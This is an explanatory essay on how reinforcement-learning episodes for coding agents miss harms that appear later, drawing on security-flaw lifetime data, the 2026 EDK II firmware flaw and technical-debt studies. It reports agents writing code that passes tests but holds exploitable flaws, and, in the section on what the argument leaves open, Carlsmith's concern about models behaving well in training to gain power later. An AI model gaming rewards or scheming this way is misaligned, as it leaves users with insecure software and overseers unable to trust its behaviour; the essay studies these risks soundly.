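# Harms that take longer to appear than an AI training episode can last

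## What a training episode can and cannot teach

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by giving its actions a numerical score, called the reward, and adjusting the system slightly to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use it to train agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, such as reading files, running commands and editing code. The reward often depends on how the task turned out, which the developer has to judge at some point, and some damage appears only later. A security flaw can sit in a program for years before anyone attacks it, and a loan that looks sound when the bank signs it can default in its fourth year. Training can correct such harms directly only if it lasts long enough to include them, or if somebody finds a way to score them early.

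In a hypothetical training episode, a coding agent has to add a feature to a document-sharing program that lets users upload a compressed archive and unpacks it. The tests unpack a few ordinary archives and check that the files arrive intact. The agent's code passes every test and earns full reward, but it never checks the file names inside an archive. Three years later, someone builds an archive whose file names make the program write outside the import folder, over files that the server depends on. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives an importer of this sort as its example of a flaw that a functional check cannot catch.

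### The update, step by step

The scoring rule here is an ordinary one. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeLift*, call it a standard recipe for training software engineering agents. Write o₁ to oₘ for the results of the m tests on the agent's final change, each of them 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The reward is then

R = o₁ × o₂ × … × oₘ

so a single failed test brings it to zero. The training in *SWE-Master* (2026) has the same all-or-nothing rule, with two sorts of test in the product: some reproduce the bug that the agent should fix, and the others guard features that already worked.

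For each update, the agent attempts the same task several times, and the training software runs the tests on each finished change. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the other attempts. (Xu and colleagues use this calculation by default; other versions make the comparison differently.) The software then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the actions in attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those in attempts with a negative advantage less probable. If four attempts at the import feature earn 1, 1, 1 and 0, each passing attempt has an advantage of 1 − 2/3 = 1/3, and the failing attempt has an advantage of 0 − 1 = −1.

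Suppose the first attempt contains the flaw and the second does not. Both passed, so both get one third. No test in the product covers the file names, so removing the flaw changes none of the o's, and therefore neither R nor the advantage. The attack happened three years after the calculation ended and is not a term in it. The update also makes everything in the first attempt a little more probable, including the missing check. If leaving out the check is the quicker way to a pass, most passing attempts will leave it out, and training will strengthen the habit.

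Outcome-based training is reinforcement learning in which the reward depends on the result of the task, not on a judgement of each step. An episode is one attempt at the task, from the first action to the last one that counts towards the reward. A training run is the whole period in which developers update one model's weights, and it includes a great many episodes.

A more finely graded reward can help a model solve more problems. Xu and colleagues give more weight to the tests that few attempts pass, and they also score the half-finished code whenever the agent stops to test its work, so that a good early step earns credit even if a later step breaks something. Their model solved 38.3% of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software problems, on a single attempt, compared with 34.6% for a model trained on the all-or-nothing reward. But all the scores in the finer reward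 come from the same tests, and grading an episode in more detail doesn't measure what happens after it.

Tests that check only whether code works miss many security flaws. Wu and colleagues built 450 tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities, wrote specifications that never mention security, and graded six leading agents with hidden functional and security tests. The agents' code worked on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but even the best agent's code both worked and passed the security tests on only 25.1%. So on at least 48% of the tasks, each agent wrote code that failed the security tests but that a purely functional reward would have counted as a success. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), more than 70% of the functionally correct code from agents contained exploitable vulnerabilities. The rates from Wu and colleagues can't be assumed to apply to everyday programming, because they set every task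 where a real vulnerability had occurred and favoured the harder cases.

Their security tests replay an attack against the running program, though, so a developer who already knows the attack can write a test for it and include that test in the reward. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, lists security alongside correctness and efficiency as an objective that a reward can cover. The flaws that an outcome-based reward leaves out are those nobody wrote a test for before the episode ended.

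### The incentivized episode

Training can directly reward or punish an action only for consequences that occur within a limited time afterward. In his report *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this period the "incentivized episode." If a model ignored consequences that came later, no training update would push it to stop.

His example is a training run that starts on 1 January 2023 and finishes on 1 July. The incentivized episode in that run cannot be longer than six months, because no update to the weights can have depended on anything that happened more than six months after an action. It can easily be shorter. The six-month limit applies only to actions on the first day, and the consequences of an action on 1 June could affect updates for only one month. If the archive flaw had dated from 1 January 2023, the attack would have come two and a half years after the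 last update.

The definition rests on ordinary causation, in which the consequence has to happen first and the update has to respond to it. A reader's comment under Carlsmith's text on the Effective Altruism Forum describes an episode as roughly everything on a causal path from an action to the reward. In the import example, one path runs from the code through the tests to the reward, while another runs through the flaw to the attack and never reaches a reward.

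Carlsmith also warns that the natural unit developers tend to call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with one user, need not be the incentivized episode. He calls this unit the "intuitive episode". In his toy case, the designers call each day an episode, and each day's agent can take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. Plain policy-gradient training, the family that includes the update above, learns to take the 1 point. But Carlsmith reports 2020 experiments in which Krueger and colleagues found that a different algorithm, Q-learning, could under some settings learn to give the points away almost 90% of the time, even though it formally ignores the reward of later episodes. Because incentives can cross episode boundaries in this way, Carlsmith advises looking at the details of the training process and running experiments. For coding agents, the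 effect is probably small wherever each attempt starts from a fresh copy of the project, since a flaw in one copy cannot affect the agent in the next, and in any case it cannot extend past the end of the training run.

### Consequences slower than the updates

Six months is a generous ceiling, and the forum post *Implicit extortion* contains an argument for a lower one. A manipulator wants money from an agent that learns by reinforcement. The manipulator never makes a threat, but does $150 of damage whenever the agent fails to hand over $100. The agent soon learns to pay, because paying is cheaper. If it still refuses one time in ten, as learning agents do in order to explore, then ten demands bring the manipulator $900 and require one act of sabotage, which costs the manipulator $500.

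A policy of paying extortionists is a mistake, even though every payment is the right choice on the day, because the policy attracts people who have noticed that the agent pays. According to the post, the agent basically cannot learn this from experience, because the bad consequences arrive on a longer timescale than its policy updates, too late for a traditional system to do credit assignment (working out which earlier action deserves the credit or blame for a later reward). By the time the new extortionists turn up, many updates have already entrenched the habit of paying, and the next update will credit or blame whatever the agent did that day.

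This limit is tighter than Carlsmith's. A harm that surfaces three months into a six-month run could in principle affect an update. But if the training software scores an attempt, updates the weights and discards the attempt, it can't re-score that attempt when the harm appears. The word "traditional" matters here, because a developer who kept old attempts and corrected their rewards later (late grading) would avoid the tighter limit, but still could not correct for harms that appear after the run ends.

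In the comments, a reader asked who the extortionists would be if reinforcement learning cannot produce agents with a long-term view, since extortion itself requires one. The post's author replied that they would be humans, AIs trained to imitate humans, and some learning agents whose reward happens to encourage extortion. The reader also worried that if people can build only short-sighted agents of this kind, short-term values will gain ground on long-term ones. The author agreed that this could happen, and gave it as a reason for having worked on alternatives to reinforcement learning. Neither of them cited experiments, but the mechanism is simple enough that anyone who thinks a standard training set-up avoids it should have to show why.

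What a training episode can teach depends partly on the designer, who decides how far ahead the agent can plan and which effects it can learn about. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), a policy white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, calls this decision "scoping the horizon" and lists it first among four choices that create risks in reinforcement learning systems. In the paper's example, a self-driving car with too short a horizon may learn to slam on the brakes just before a stop sign, which wears out the brakes and makes other drivers defensive. With too long a horizon, it may drive far below the speed limit to save fuel or to prepare for a crowded junction miles ahead, and anger the drivers behind it.

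Brake wear is a small example of a delayed harm, and a longer horizon would catch it. But Gilbert and colleagues deny that a longer horizon is inherently better. To extend the horizon, a designer has to combine information that nobody had organised for this purpose before, and may move it between people who had good reasons to keep it separate. Training can also miss some effects because the surroundings change in response to the system, as when video makers turn to outrage because a recommendation algorithm favours it. Even a consequence inside the horizon may count for very little, because designers commonly apply a discount, which multiplies a reward by a constant factor for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.99, a penalty 1,000 steps away keeps about 0.004% of its weight.

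### Three clocks

Claims about "long" tasks mix up three quantities, and only one of them bears on delayed harm.

A model's task horizon is the length of task that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length is measured in human working time, which is how long a skilled person would need for the task. The best-known series of such measurements is *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do. As METR (2026) stressed in a note on the measure's limits, a two-hour horizon means that the agent can replace about two hours of human labour half the time. People often misread it as meaning that the agent can work alone for two hours.

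The agent's running time is how long the agent itself takes. On tasks it completes, this is typically several times shorter than the time a person would need. Calendar time is the total time that passes from start to finish, and it can be much longer than running time. METR estimates that the thousand or so runs in one of its evaluations should take about a day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks because equipment fails and people have to review the results.

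Running training attempts in parallel gives a model more experience, but it doesn't give harms more time to appear. Suppose an agent takes 8 hours to do a task that would take an engineer a 40-hour week, and a developer runs 1,000 attempts side by side overnight. Together, the attempts represent 40,000 hours of human work and 8,000 hours of running time, which is most of a year, but each attempt is scored on at most 8 hours of consequences. Similarly, a three-year task horizon would not by itself mean that a model had learned from harms that take three years to appear, because the model might finish a three-year project in weeks. How long episodes could become in calendar time depends on how long developers are willing to wait.

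### Harm delay and recognition delay

The three years in the import example are a harm delay, the calendar time from an action to the start of the damage it causes. But nobody can penalize the agent for the break-in before learning of it. Suppose the agent's code goes live in March 2026 and the attacker gets in during March 2029. The company notices that November, and in January 2030 an investigator traces the break-in to the import feature. The ten months from the break-in to the investigator's finding are the recognition delay, the time from the start of the damage until someone has both noticed it and found its cause. A reward that depends on the real outcome can't be given until both delays have passed, which here takes three years and ten months.

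The harm delay and the recognition delay call for different remedies. Developers have little control over when an attacker finds a flaw. How soon a victim notices the harm depends on logs, audits, and whether anyone is inclined to look, and spending money can shorten that delay. A payroll program that underpays staff from its first day has no harm delay but may have a recognition delay of years. Training could in principle address that harm at once, simply by having a person check the payslips.

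Both delays differ from a flaw's lifetime in the code, which is the time between the change that introduces it and the change that fixes it. If a maintainer fixes a flaw before anyone attacks it, the flaw has a lifetime but does no harm.

### What the argument leaves open

This shows only that no update will penalise the agent for the attack, not that the agent will write the flaw. Carlsmith notes that a model rewarded for collecting gold coins within ten minutes could still end up with the goal of collecting as many as possible over all time, provided that this goal does well enough in the ten-minute window. He adds that some humans care about effects a trillion years away, though evolution has never selected for them. A coding agent may likewise avoid a harm that training never punished, but whether caution learned on short tasks extends that far is an empirical question. Training that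 doesn't penalise later effects also leaves room for dangerous long-term goals. Carlsmith's own concern was with models that behave well in training in order to gain power later, and he put the chance of this at about 25% for a goal-directed model that is somewhat more capable than humans and is trained on varied long tasks by standard methods.

The argument also doesn't cover rewards based on a forecast. If a human scores an action by predicting where it will lead, the update responds to that prediction, before the consequence occurs. Carlsmith deliberately excludes such cases from the incentivized episode, but notes that they could produce models that plan far ahead. In a 2025 interview on the podcast AXRP, the researcher David Lindner described a training method of this kind, in which the agent's own planning stays short-sighted and the feedback rewards plans that a human understands and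 judges to be good in the long term. In the import example, that human would be a reviewer who reads the code in 2026, sees that nothing checks the file names, and lowers the score. The agent then learns from the reviewer's knowledge of old attacks, but it can't learn more about the future than the reviewer can predict.

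## Security flaws that stay hidden for years: the server firmware flaw of 2026

In the import example, three years passed before an attacker used the archive flaw, which is not long for a security flaw. In October 2026 the public learned of one that had been in server firmware since April 2008. Firmware is the built-in software that prepares a computer's hardware and then loads the operating system. The flaw is in EDK II, which is open-source firmware code. A community project called TianoCore maintains EDK II, and firmware suppliers such as AMI, Insyde and Phoenix base their own products on it, according to the French technology site Clubic.

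People wrote the faulty code, since no AI system could write firmware in 2008. The case is therefore evidence of how long a flaw can go unnoticed, but it can't be used to judge how well AI agents program.

The flaw is in the code that starts a server over the network, which data centres use to install many machines at once. The code gets the length of certain incoming messages wrong, so an oversized message can overwrite neighbouring memory and stop the server from starting. At worst, an attacker who is already on the network and knows the exact firmware version can run code before the operating system and its defences load. TianoCore rates the flaw, listed publicly as CVE-2026-97631, at 9.5 out of 10 for severity. Ordinary messages do not trigger it, so a test that checked whether a server started over the network could have passed at any time in those 18 years.

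### From April 2008 to the patch

Quarkslab's *PixieFAIL* described nine other vulnerabilities in EDK II's network code but not this one. Several later fuzzing projects, which feed a program large amounts of malformed input to see what breaks, evidently missed it too, according to TecnoAndroid's *UEFI, falla da 9,5 su 10 in TianoCore EDK II*. The network package had no designated maintainer from 2023, according to IlSoftware.it's *Secure Boot, Google e Anthropic scoprono una falla UEFI*.

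In May 2026, Google's Gemini-based code-review system flagged the flaw. Google's engineers then confirmed in the laboratory that it could defeat Secure Boot, the check meant to stop unauthorised software from loading at start-up. In early September, an unreleased research model at the AI company Anthropic independently found the same flaw from the source code alone. ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026) gives this chronology, summarising a report in The Hacker News.

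The people who found the flaw planned to keep it secret until January 2027 so that manufacturers could prepare. But that September AMI posted a proposed fix publicly on GitHub, and anyone who read it could see where the flaw was. TianoCore merged the fix into EDK II on 15 October and published its advisory a week later.

Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026), published on 30 November, gave the flaw's age as 18 years. Clubic and TecnoAndroid had reported 16 years in October, but the higher figure is correct because both companies that found the flaw trace the faulty calculation to a change made in April 2008. The flaw therefore existed for 18 years before it was first discovered and 18 and a half years before it was fixed. The second figure is its vulnerability lifetime.

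No server became safer on 15 October, because firmware suppliers first had to adopt the corrected code, server makers then had to build a new version for each model, and owners had to install it. HPE had builds ready by mid-November. Supermicro was publishing them model by model and supplying them for many older boards only on request. ThreatRoundup reports Anthropic's estimate that critical fixes of this sort take 6 to 12 months or more to reach machines in use. HD Moore, who created the security-testing tool Metasploit, told reporters that the flaw would probably remain indefinitely in systems that manufacturers no longer support.

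By early December nobody had reported an attack that used the flaw, although code for one was already public. The harm delay is therefore unknown, but it will be more than 18 years if an attack comes. A developer who wanted to penalise an agent for such a mistake could do so once someone found the flaw, without waiting for an attack. In this case that would have meant waiting from April 2008 until May 2026.

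### How long flaws usually last

Eighteen years is long even for a security flaw. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) measured how long such flaws normally remain in software. They collected 5,914 catalogued vulnerabilities from 11 large open-source projects, including the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system), the browsers Firefox and Chromium, and OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the traffic on the internet. They found the change that fixed each vulnerability, but dating the change that introduced it was harder.

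Projects keep a history showing which past change last touched each line of code. The researchers took the lines that a fix removed, and certain lines next to the ones it added, and looked up who had last changed them and when. Several past changes usually came up, so they averaged the dates, giving more weight to a change that came up more often. If change i came up bᵢ times and has the date dᵢ, the estimated date of introduction is

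d = (b₁d₁ + … + bₙdₙ) / (b₁ + … + bₙ)

Suppose a fix leads back three times to a change from January 2010 and once to a change from January 2014. The weighted average gives an estimate of January 2011, when nobody may have touched the code. Such errors don't matter for an average over many flaws, provided they roughly cancel.

Alexopoulos and colleagues tested the method on 1,171 vulnerabilities whose true origin others had already traced by hand. It overestimated the average lifetime by 117 days, while an older method, which took the most recent candidate as the origin, underestimated it by 347 days. Errors for single flaws were large, with a standard deviation of more than 900 days, so the researchers reported averages only for groups of at least 20. The margin of error is about 395 days either way for a group of 20 and about 176 days for a group of 100.

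Across all the projects, the mean lifetime of a flaw was 1,501 days, or about four years, and the median was just under three years. Chromium's flaws lasted about two years on average, the Linux kernel's nearly five and OpenSSL's about seven. Flaws in tcpdump, a tool for recording network traffic, lasted longest, averaging more than eight and a half years. Within a single project, lifetimes did not differ significantly by type of flaw.

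The lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution. In such a distribution a flaw has the same chance of being fixed next month however long it has already lasted, as if finding it were a matter of luck that nobody's earlier efforts improve. With a mean of four years, the share of flaws fixed within t years is

1 − exp(−t/4)

The table applies this formula to several lengths of time, with the means for Chromium and OpenSSL alongside.

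| Time since the flaw entered the code | Fixed, 4-year mean | Fixed, 2-year mean (Chromium) | Fixed, 7-year mean (OpenSSL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 0.05% | 0.09% | 0.03% |
| 1 week | 0.5% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 6 months | 12% | 22% | 7% |
| 8.6 months | 16% | 30% | 10% |
| 1 year | 22% | 39% | 13% |
| 4 years | 63% | 86% | 44% |

A 16-hour episode would therefore last long enough to include the fix for about one flaw in 2,200. Carlsmith's six-month training run would include the fix for about one in eight, and only for code that the agent wrote on the first day. Even these shares overstate how many flaws would be fixed during training, because they come from software that millions of people use and that researchers and attackers inspect, while an agent's practice code sits in a copy of the project that nobody runs.

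Extending the exponential curve to 18.5 years suggests that about 1% of flaws would still be unfixed by then, which would make the EDK II flaw rare but not anomalous. This estimate is rough because the curve fits the data well only up to about 11.5 years, a range that covers 94% of the flaws.

### Damage, and the flaws nobody has found

An attack can come before the fix, after it or never, so these lifetimes don't measure how long harm takes to appear. Alexopoulos and colleagues divide the history of a flaw into four phases: nobody knows of it; somebody knows but the public doesn't; the public knows but there is no fix; and a fix exists but some machines lack it. An attack is possible in any phase after the first. The lifetime covers the first three phases together, so it can't show whether an attacker or a researcher found the flaw first. It doesn't include the fourth phase, which the EDK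 II flaw is now in.

The average also includes only flaws that somebody has found. Those still hidden in the 11 projects will tend to have long lifetimes when they are found, so four years is probably an underestimate of how long flaws last. The Linux kernel's present version history begins partway through the kernel's life, so a flaw older than that history appears to be only as old as the first entry. Alexopoulos and colleagues therefore dropped such cases from their hand-checked set. They also found that the average lifetime of the flaws fixed in a given year was rising. In the hand-checked kernel data, it rose by about five months a year between 2011 and 2020, in step with the growing age of the code.

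However, where one catalogue entry covers several mistakes, the researchers dated it from the oldest, which lengthens the estimate. All 11 projects are large, written mainly in C or C++, and have at least 100 catalogued vulnerabilities each, so people had been examining them closely. The figures may not apply to a company's internal software, where fewer outsiders look and a flaw could last longer.

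### Code that is too young to count

Wu and colleagues replayed known attacks against agents' code, which measures flaws on the day the agent writes them. These tests can't measure how long an unfamiliar flaw will stay hidden. Counting the vulnerabilities that people have so far traced to AI-written code can't measure this either, because that code is too new.

Suppose agents have been adding code at a steady pace for exactly two years, and suppose their flaws have the same four-year mean lifetime as everyone else's. The share fixed by the end of the two years is

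1 − (4/2) × (1 − exp(−2/4)) ≈ 21%

The fixed flaws would have an average lifetime of only about seven months, because no flaw in the sample can be more than two years old. An analyst who looked only at these would conclude that flaws in AI-written code are found more than six times as fast as flaws in human code, even though the calculation assumed no difference. A low count of serious vulnerabilities would be just as misleading, because nearly four-fifths of them would still be in the code. If an agent had made the EDK II mistake in 2025 and it stayed hidden as long, nobody would find it until 2043.

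The early counts are consistent with agents writing slower-acting flaws than people do, fewer such flaws, or more obvious ones.

### Old flaws and new tools

All the lifetimes above come from a period when people did most of the searching for flaws. Two AI systems found the EDK II flaw within about four months of each other, after 18 years in which no human reviewer had reported it. If AI systems can now find such flaws routinely, the four-year average may overstate how long future flaws will stay hidden.

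There is a good deal of evidence that AI models can find flaws that have stayed hidden for years. In April 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic's new Claude Mythos AI model has apparently found thousands of vulnerabilities*. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, used the company's coding tool to find a Linux kernel flaw dating from 2003, according to InfoQ's *Claude Code Used to Find Remotely Exploitable Linux Kernel Vulnerability* (2026). Models have also found flaws in actively maintained code. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports 22 vulnerabilities that an earlier Claude model found in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes the browser, rated 14 of them as high severity, equal to almost a fifth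 of the high-severity flaws it fixed in 2025.

A Microsoft researcher and an intern spent three months scanning parts of the Linux kernel with an unreleased AI tool and reported 59 bugs. ITPro's *AI discovers another decade-old security flaw* gives their average age as more than eight years, and three were over 20. If every flaw were equally easy to find and programmers added new ones at a steady rate, the average age of the flaws in the kernel at any moment would equal the mean lifetime of a flaw, which was under five years in the data from Alexopoulos and colleagues. The higher age may partly reflect which parts Microsoft scanned and how much the kernel has aged since 2022, but it would also be higher if people find the easy flaws early and the hard ones accumulate. As AI tools find these older flaws, the average lifetime of the flaws fixed each year will rise for a while, even if new flaws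 are caught sooner.

To be useful in training, a tool has to find flaws that aren't already known. A tool that reads source code can check it before anyone deploys it, so a developer could run the tool before the episode ends and count the result in the reward. How much that would help depends on how many flaws the tool catches, which can be estimated from figures published by the security firm Forescout. Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices with no vendor left to patch* (2026) reports that the firm's researchers used ordinary code scanners and AI agents to examine ten TCP/IP stacks, the components through which devices communicate over a network. They confirmed 99 vulnerabilities, 66 of them previously unknown. The automated analysis took about 10 hours and the checking about 80, compared with roughly nine months of manual analysis in an earlier project on similar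 software.

Forescout also compared the results with 82 vulnerabilities that people had already found, and the system had rediscovered 33 of them (40%). Under the four-year mean, about two years pass before 40% of flaws are fixed. On these numbers, a scan on the first day would do more for training than lengthening an episode from a week to a year, which raises the share of flaws fixed during the episode only from 0.5% to 22%.

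That comparison favours the scan, because Forescout's researchers drew their scanning rules from earlier investigations, and seven of the ten stacks had already been through such an investigation. The scan did best on memory errors in code that handles network traffic, a category that includes the EDK II flaw, and worse on mistakes in logic or design. The 60% of flaws that it missed would stay hidden as before. False alarms matter too, since only 99 of the 312 distinct candidates survived testing and review. If a reward had penalised code for every raw candidate, about two in three penalties would have fallen on sound code.

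Newer models may well do better on both counts, and 40% is not necessarily the limit. The previous wave of automation still gives some reason for caution. Fuzzers are good at provoking memory errors, yet Alexopoulos and colleagues found that their introduction had not significantly shortened the lifetimes of memory-related flaws, though they called for more research before drawing firm conclusions. Unlike fuzzers, AI tools can read code and reason about it, which is how Anthropic's model found a flaw that the fuzzing projects had missed.

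### From finding to fixing

Finding flaws has become much faster than fixing them. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) listed 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities that its models had found in open-source software in the year to 2 November 2026. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94%, a far better rate than Forescout's. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to the software's maintainers, who had patched 629, or about 12%. That proportion will rise, as many of the reports were recent. Some reports will turn out to be false alarms, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of them without outside review. Even so, the company says that human review, not discovery, limits the whole process. Maintainers also have more work than they can easily handle. The PostgreSQL database team delayed its autumn release by three weeks to fit in the extra bug fixes, which had risen by 86% since the previous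 version.

A small fix can take just as long to reach users. In the summer of 2026 Jérémy Jean, a cryptographer at France's national cybersecurity agency, discovered a flaw in the Linux kernel's firewall code that dated from January 2006, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn hackers can crack Linux firewalls using a 21-year-old security flaw*. The fix is a single line of code, written with the help of OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Its author submitted it on 22 August, and the kernel's maintainers merged it in October. In December the standard versions of Debian and Ubuntu, two of the most widely used Linux systems, still lacked it, as Cnews.cz's *Kritická díra v linuxovém jádře* reported.

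Slow patching need not delay training, because a developer could correct the reward for a piece of code as soon as someone confirms the flaw. It does matter for the damage, because attackers can also use AI to find flaws. Anthropic reports that engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview to look for serious flaws overnight and had a complete, working attack by morning. A published fix makes the search even easier by showing where to look. EDK II's maintainers now argue that keeping a flaw secret achieves little when somebody else's AI can easily find it again. Attackers could therefore cause harm sooner, while patches reach users no faster than before.

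Some machines will never get the patch. Some of the products Forescout found vulnerable no longer have a vendor to write one. Flaws can also linger after a patch is issued. The security start-up Calif used an OpenAI model to find a flaw in the programming language Java and expects it to linger for five to ten years, although Oracle has already issued an update, according to Engadget's *AI found a hole in Java, and it starts with 'AAAAAAAA...'*.

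## Technical debt in projects that adopt coding agents

Technical debt is the result of shortcuts in code that save work now but make every later change slower or riskier. Programmers call the extra work "interest", and they repay the debt by rewriting the code properly. Unlike a security flaw, which can cost nothing for 18 years, technical debt starts costing money almost at once, but in amounts so small that people rarely notice them.

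Suppose an agent has to add a second currency to a shop's billing program. The proper way is to change how the program handles prices everywhere. The agent copies the billing code instead and adapts the copy, which saves 40 hours of work. From then on, the shop's programmers have to make every billing change twice, which costs them 2 extra hours a month. After t months, the shortcut has saved

40 − 2t hours

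If a software shop saves 40 hours by using a coding agent, but the resulting technical debt adds 2 hours of work a month, the saving is gone after 20 months. After three years, the debt has added 72 hours of work, for a net loss of 32 hours. A score taken on the first day would still show a gain of 40 hours.

A longer episode would help here only if it were much longer. At the end of a six-month training run like Carlsmith's, the shortcut has still saved a net 28 hours, so an update based on the actual hours saved and lost up to that point would reward the agent for taking it. Each extra month of waiting catches a few more security flaws, but every measurement of this debt before month 20 shows a net saving, even though the shortcut eventually loses time.

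Taking on technical debt is sometimes reasonable. If the shop scraps the program after a year, the shortcut has saved it 16 hours. The recognition delay can also be much longer than the harm delay, because no project records the hours that cleaner code would have saved.

### Speed and complexity after adopting Cursor

No record shows the interest on technical debt, so researchers have to estimate it by comparing projects. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) studied 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. The researchers dated each project's adoption from the first appearance of a file of instructions for Cursor alongside its code, and these dates run from January 2024 to March 2025. Most of the projects were small, with a median of three contributors.

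Projects that try new tools may already be growing faster than others, so comparing them with the average project would be misleading. Hao He and colleagues estimated how likely each project was to adopt Cursor, given its age, its activity in each of the previous six months and its earlier history. They then matched each adopter with three non-adopters that had looked about equally likely to adopt and used the same main programming language. This produced 1,380 distinct comparison projects, since several adopters could share a match.

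The researchers then compared changes instead of levels, a method called difference-in-differences. If an adopter goes from 1,000 new lines of code a month to 1,500 while similar projects go from 1,000 to 1,200, the extra 300 lines are attributed to Cursor, an increase of 25% over the expected 1,200. In practice, the researchers fitted a statistical model to all the months in which a project was not using Cursor, predicted what each adopter would have done without it, and averaged the differences between the predicted and actual results. This average measures the effect of Cursor only if adopters would otherwise have followed the same trend as their matches. No test can prove that, but the two groups did not differ significantly in the months before adoption.

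In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as predicted and made 55% more commits (saved sets of changes). In the second month, commits were 14.5% above the prediction. He and colleagues found no significant gain in speed from month three to month six, the last month they give estimates for.

The signs of debt lasted longer. The researchers scanned each project every month with SonarQube, a program that looks for likely faults and scores how hard code is to understand. On average, warnings rose by 30% and complexity by 42%, and neither returned to its old level within the six months. The paper's discussion section gives the rise in complexity as 25%, which doesn't match its results. The share of duplicated code, the kind of debt in the billing example, did not change significantly.

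### Did the debt slow the projects down?

He and colleagues also estimated how much debt in one month reduces the code that a project adds in the next. The influence could run both ways, since fast work may create debt. They therefore used complexity from two and three months earlier to isolate the part of the current figure that this month's events could not have caused. With L for the lines added next month and C for complexity now, their estimate is

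log L = −0.718 × log C + other terms

where the other terms include the project's size, its previous speed and whether it used Cursor. Doubling the complexity multiplies next month's output by 2^(−0.718), or about 0.61, a fall of 39%. The coefficient for warnings is −0.588, so doubling the warnings reduces output by about 33%. The paper's text gives larger falls, of 64.5% and 50.3%, but these don't follow from its coefficients if both quantities are logarithms, as its own break-even calculations imply.

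By the same formula, the 42% rise in complexity would reduce output by about 22%, but adopting Cursor multiplies output by 2.8 in the same model. He and colleagues calculate that cancelling this gain would take roughly a threefold increase in complexity or a fivefold increase in warnings, which they call unlikely. They suspect that many developers also became frustrated with Cursor and stopped using it. Their data give this some support, since output stayed higher in months when developers were still editing Cursor's instruction file. In the abstract, they describe debt as a major factor in the slowdown, but their estimates are more consistent with a smaller role.

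Also in the agents' favour, much of the rise in warnings came from the amount of new code. Once the researchers held codebase size and development speed constant, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, though complexity was still 9% higher than in comparable projects. A team that writes twice as much code with the same rate of faults still has twice as many faults to deal with, even though it is working no less carefully.

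### Agents as a first AI tool or a second

In January 2026, three of the same researchers published a similar study, *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026), of agents that submit whole pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project can accept or reject. They compared 401 projects where an agent was the first visible AI tool with 606 matched projects, and 117 projects that had used an AI code editor before adopting an agent with 73 matched projects. Most of the adopters started in the spring or early summer of 2025, and the data end that November, so the estimates again stop at six months.

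The table gives the average effects after adoption in both studies. An asterisk marks a change that was not statistically significant.

| Outcome | Cursor adopters | Agent as first AI tool | Agent after an AI editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | +2.6%* | +36.3% | +3.1%* |
| Lines added | +28.6% | +76.6% | −6.3%* |
| Warnings | +30.3% | +17.7% | +19.0%* |
| Complexity | +41.6% | +34.9% | +42.9% |
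| Duplicated code | +7.0%* | +7.9%* | −0.9%* |

Projects whose first AI tool was a coding agent took on technical debt and kept adding code quickly. The lines they added roughly tripled in the first month and remained 49% to 109% above the prediction in the months up to the sixth. Code complexity rose from 21% above the prediction in the month of adoption to 49% by month five. Projects that had already used an AI editor briefly made extra commits, but by month six they were adding 61% fewer lines than predicted. That last figure is uncertain because it comes from a small group of projects and an even smaller comparison group.

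Complexity rose by similar amounts in both groups, but one group sped up and the other slowed down, so complexity alone can't explain the slowdown. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the projects with AI editors had already made the easy gains, and that the work of reviewing and coordinating the agents' changes offset the remaining ones.

The researchers also admit a flaw in the comparison. In the projects with AI editors, complexity was already significantly above the prediction two months before they adopted agents, and the agents can't have caused that. Matching can only account for what GitHub records. A team that is about to build a large new feature may adopt an agent for that reason, and its code would have become more complex even without the agent.

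He and colleagues did find larger rises in warnings and complexity where the people who used Cursor made at least 80% of the commits. This makes coincidence less likely, but a team building a large feature could produce the same pattern. On the other hand, some of the comparison projects probably used AI tools that left no trace, which would make the measured effects too small.

### How much attention agent-written code gets later

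In May 2026, Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues reported in *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* that people spent less time fixing agents' code than human code, the opposite of what we would expect if agents' code carried more debt. They compared 508 files created by agents with 508 created by people in the same 100 projects over the same period, and followed each file for at least six months, until the end of January 2026.

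The agents' files received 1,543 later changes, and the human-written files received 1,695. The agents' files changed about half as often in the first month, but the gap narrowed from the fourth month. They had 181 bug fixes, 36% fewer than the 284 in the human-written files. New features made up 22% of changes to the agents' files, compared with 15% for the human-written files, and the researchers suspect that the agents' original code often covered too little of what the project needed.

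People made 83% of the changes to the agents' files, so if technical debt in those files created extra work, people did most of it. Sawada and colleagues also warn that a file with few changes doesn't necessarily contain good code. The program may hardly use the file, or developers may avoid it because they find it hard to understand. In the second case, the file has a lot of technical debt despite having few changes.

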